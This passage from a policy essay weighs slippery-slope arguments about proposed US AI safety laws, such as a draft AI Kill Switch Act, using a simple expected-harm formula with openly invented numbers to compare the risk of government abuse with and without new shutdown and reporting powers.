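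Tolerance of small changes is a third mechanism. Voters and reporters have limited time, so they may ignore a series of steps that they would have resisted as a single proposal. Under the draft act, Homeland Security could widen the definition of a covered company a little every year. The rules for cloud providers offer some evidence of this mechanism. Presidents used an emergency over foreign hackers to justify first identity checks and then reports of AI training, without a vote in Congress. But President Trump later revoked the order behind the AI part, so the sequence was reversible.

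Political momentum depends on legislators' guesses about who is powerful. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, some members of Congress might conclude that AI safety groups were winning and support their next bill. There is little evidence for this effect. New York and Illinois passed laws like California's, but they shared its concerns and might have passed them without its example. Momentum is also unlikely to lead to abuse, because it would mainly help people who want more safety rules, and most of them have no interest in punishing a president's critics.

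Even when a bad use follows a new power, the power may not have caused it. Volokh relied mainly on hypothetical examples because it is hard to know what would have happened without the first step. The Incidental Economist adds that two policies may share a motive. A president who wanted to control AI companies might sign a shutdown law and also exclude a disfavoured company from contracts, but the exclusion could have happened without the law.

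### The test in symbols

A sound argument therefore has to compare the risk of abuse with the power and without it. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance of abuse if the legislature grants the power, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance if it refuses. *H* is the harm that the abuse would do, and *B* is the safety benefit of the power, in the same units. Granting the power is worth *B* − *p*<sub>1</sub>*H*, while refusing it is worth −*p*<sub>0</sub>*H*. The legislature should refuse only if:

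(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *H* > *B*

This is ordinary decision theory, which Corner and colleagues mention as a possible rational basis for telling strong slippery-slope arguments from weak ones.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that abuse would do 100 units of harm, the power has a safety benefit of 10 units, and the chance of abuse if the power is granted is 30 percent.

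| Chance of abuse without the power | Chance added by the power | Expected harm added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 points | 25 | Refuse |
| 20% | 10 points | 10 | Neither is better |
| 25% | 5 points | 5 | Grant |
| 40% | −10 points | −10 | Grant, even with no safety benefit |

The power is equally dangerous in every row, and only *p*<sub>0</sub> changes the answer. A critic who multiplies 30 percent by 100 and compares the result with 10 is assuming that refusing the power would eliminate the risk. Supporters make the opposite mistake if they argue only that officials can already abuse older laws, because that is also true in the first row, where the legislature should still refuse the power.

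Safeguards can also change whether a power is worth granting. Suppose *p*<sub>0</sub> is 10 percent. Granting the original power would add 20 units of expected harm for a benefit of 10, so the legislature should refuse. Now suppose a requirement for court approval cuts *p*<sub>1</sub> to 15 percent but slows the government enough to reduce the benefit to 8. The added harm would be only 5, so the legislature should grant the power.

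The formula assumes that abuse does the same harm under old and new laws, but a new power might make abuse more harmful. If the chance of abuse is 30 percent under both, but the harm is 40 under the older laws and 100 under the new one, expected harm rises from 12 to 30. That increase of 18 exceeds the benefit of 10.

People can also agree about the risk of abuse but disagree about the benefit. If a power reduces the chance of a disaster costing 100,000 units by one in 10,000, its benefit is 10 units. Someone who puts the reduction at one in 1,000 gets a benefit of 100 and would grant the power in every row of the table. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

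### The case against the machinery

*Misalignment by design* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the "governance machinery" around AI should not take root at all. It argues that AI makes it much cheaper for governments to monitor and classify people, and that once they have this capacity, the pressure to use it "will be immense". This is a cost-lowering argument, mainly about the government's own use of AI. It applies well to a safety power that gives agencies copies of models or records of users' conversations, but less well to a power that only delays a release.

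The institute also thinks the federal government mostly should not regulate AI and should rely instead on liability and existing rules against wrongs such as fraud and negligence. To that extent it rejects the first premise, so its conclusion does not depend entirely on a slippery slope. Its response to the June 2026 executive order is closer to Schauer's model. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews credits the order with rejecting formal licensing but warns that "cooperation" on cybersecurity could turn into industrial policy. The administration's charges for chip export licences make that fear realistic.

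The essay on FIRE's website, by the head of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, is mainly about rules on what AI may say. It warns that a safety net can become "a dragnet for dissent". In one of its examples, the Indian government accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini chatbot said some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. Google then restricted Gemini's answers about Modi for much of 2024.

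That example supports the fear of political pressure, but it also shows that a government can apply this pressure without a new AI safety statute. It therefore raises the estimates of both *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub>. The slippery-slope argument is strongest against laws that define safety by the content of answers. A law limited to biological weapons or stolen model weights gives officials fewer opportunities to object to an opinion.

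### The risk of having no statute

Leicht shares the critics' distrust of concentrated power but wants Congress to pass a minimal law soon. Developers already comply with requests that no clear statute supports, partly because they fear what officials would otherwise do. In Leicht's view, new restrictions tend to begin as overreach and soften after protests, but some part of them remains. The June 2026 export order is one such improvised restriction. If this account is right, *p*<sub>0</sub> is already high.

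A limited statute could reduce the risk by giving officials a lawful way to act in a real emergency. They could no longer say that an ill-fitting export law was their only tool, and judges might be less willing to interpret the older law broadly once Congress had written a specific one. These effects are plausible, but nobody can yet measure them for AI.

Refusing a power now may lead to a worse one later. Leicht cites the USA PATRIOT Act as a law passed by Congress in a scramble that gave the executive more power. Legislators had rejected its section on secret searches in calmer times. Volokh accepts that refusing a modest step can provoke a backlash that brings about the result its opponents feared. An estimate of *p*<sub>0</sub> must therefore include the chance that Congress writes a much broader law after an AI disaster.

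The critics can answer, with good reason, that a new statute may add to the old powers without replacing them, as both the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's framework would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the older powers carry a 20 percent chance of abuse and the new one a separate 15 percent chance, with *H* still at 100 and *B* at 10.

| Effect on the older powers | Chance of abuse with the statute | Expected harm added | Better choice |
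|---|---|---|---|
| They stay as they are | 1 − (0.80 × 0.85) = 32% | 12 | Refuse |
| Their risk falls by half | 1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5% | 3.5 | Grant |
| The statute replaces them | 15% | −5 | Grant |

The first two rows treat the risks as independent, which probably overstates what the new statute adds. An official determined to punish a company needs only one power that works, so a second makes little difference unless it is easier to use or does more damage. But a second power can matter a great deal when a court blocks the first. Anthropic won its case against one Pentagon designation but remained excluded under the other.

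Older cases suggest that replacing a broad power with a narrower one helps. Britain's tighter stop-and-search power could limit mass searches because section 44 no longer applied. Replacement helped less in the United States, where the narrower 1977 law on emergency economic powers did not prevent the emergency tariffs, though its text gave the Supreme Court grounds to strike them down.

### When each side is right

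A slippery-slope argument can be sound against one clause of a bill but not another. It is sound against a clause that lets officials do something harmful that they cannot easily do now. Export and procurement laws give them no easy way to suspend one American's chatbot account, so *p*<sub>0</sub> is fairly low. The draft AI Kill Switch Act would create that power, and suspending accounts unrelated to an incident would do little for safety. Congress should reject that part even if it wants the rest of the bill.

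Supporters have the better case on shutdowns, because the Commerce Department has already taken two models away from every user without going to court. A statute would probably lower the risk if it required a judge's approval except in an emergency and barred officials from using export law to cut off Americans. Without that bar, supporters would have to show that officials would use the new procedure instead of export law. If the new power were also faster or could do more damage, the critics would probably be right about shutdowns too.

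The strength of a slippery-slope argument against a power to collect information depends largely on what the records contain. Officials cannot misuse data that nobody has gathered, so a new reporting duty usually starts from a low *p*<sub>0</sub>. The results of a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would be of little use against a political opponent, and the test's safety benefit could be large. Users' conversations are far more useful to an investigator with another purpose, so a law that required companies to hand them over would need a much larger safety benefit to be justified.

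Both probabilities also depend on who holds office. A legislator who trusts the current president may put them near zero, but later presidents will also be able to use the older laws and a statute with no end date.
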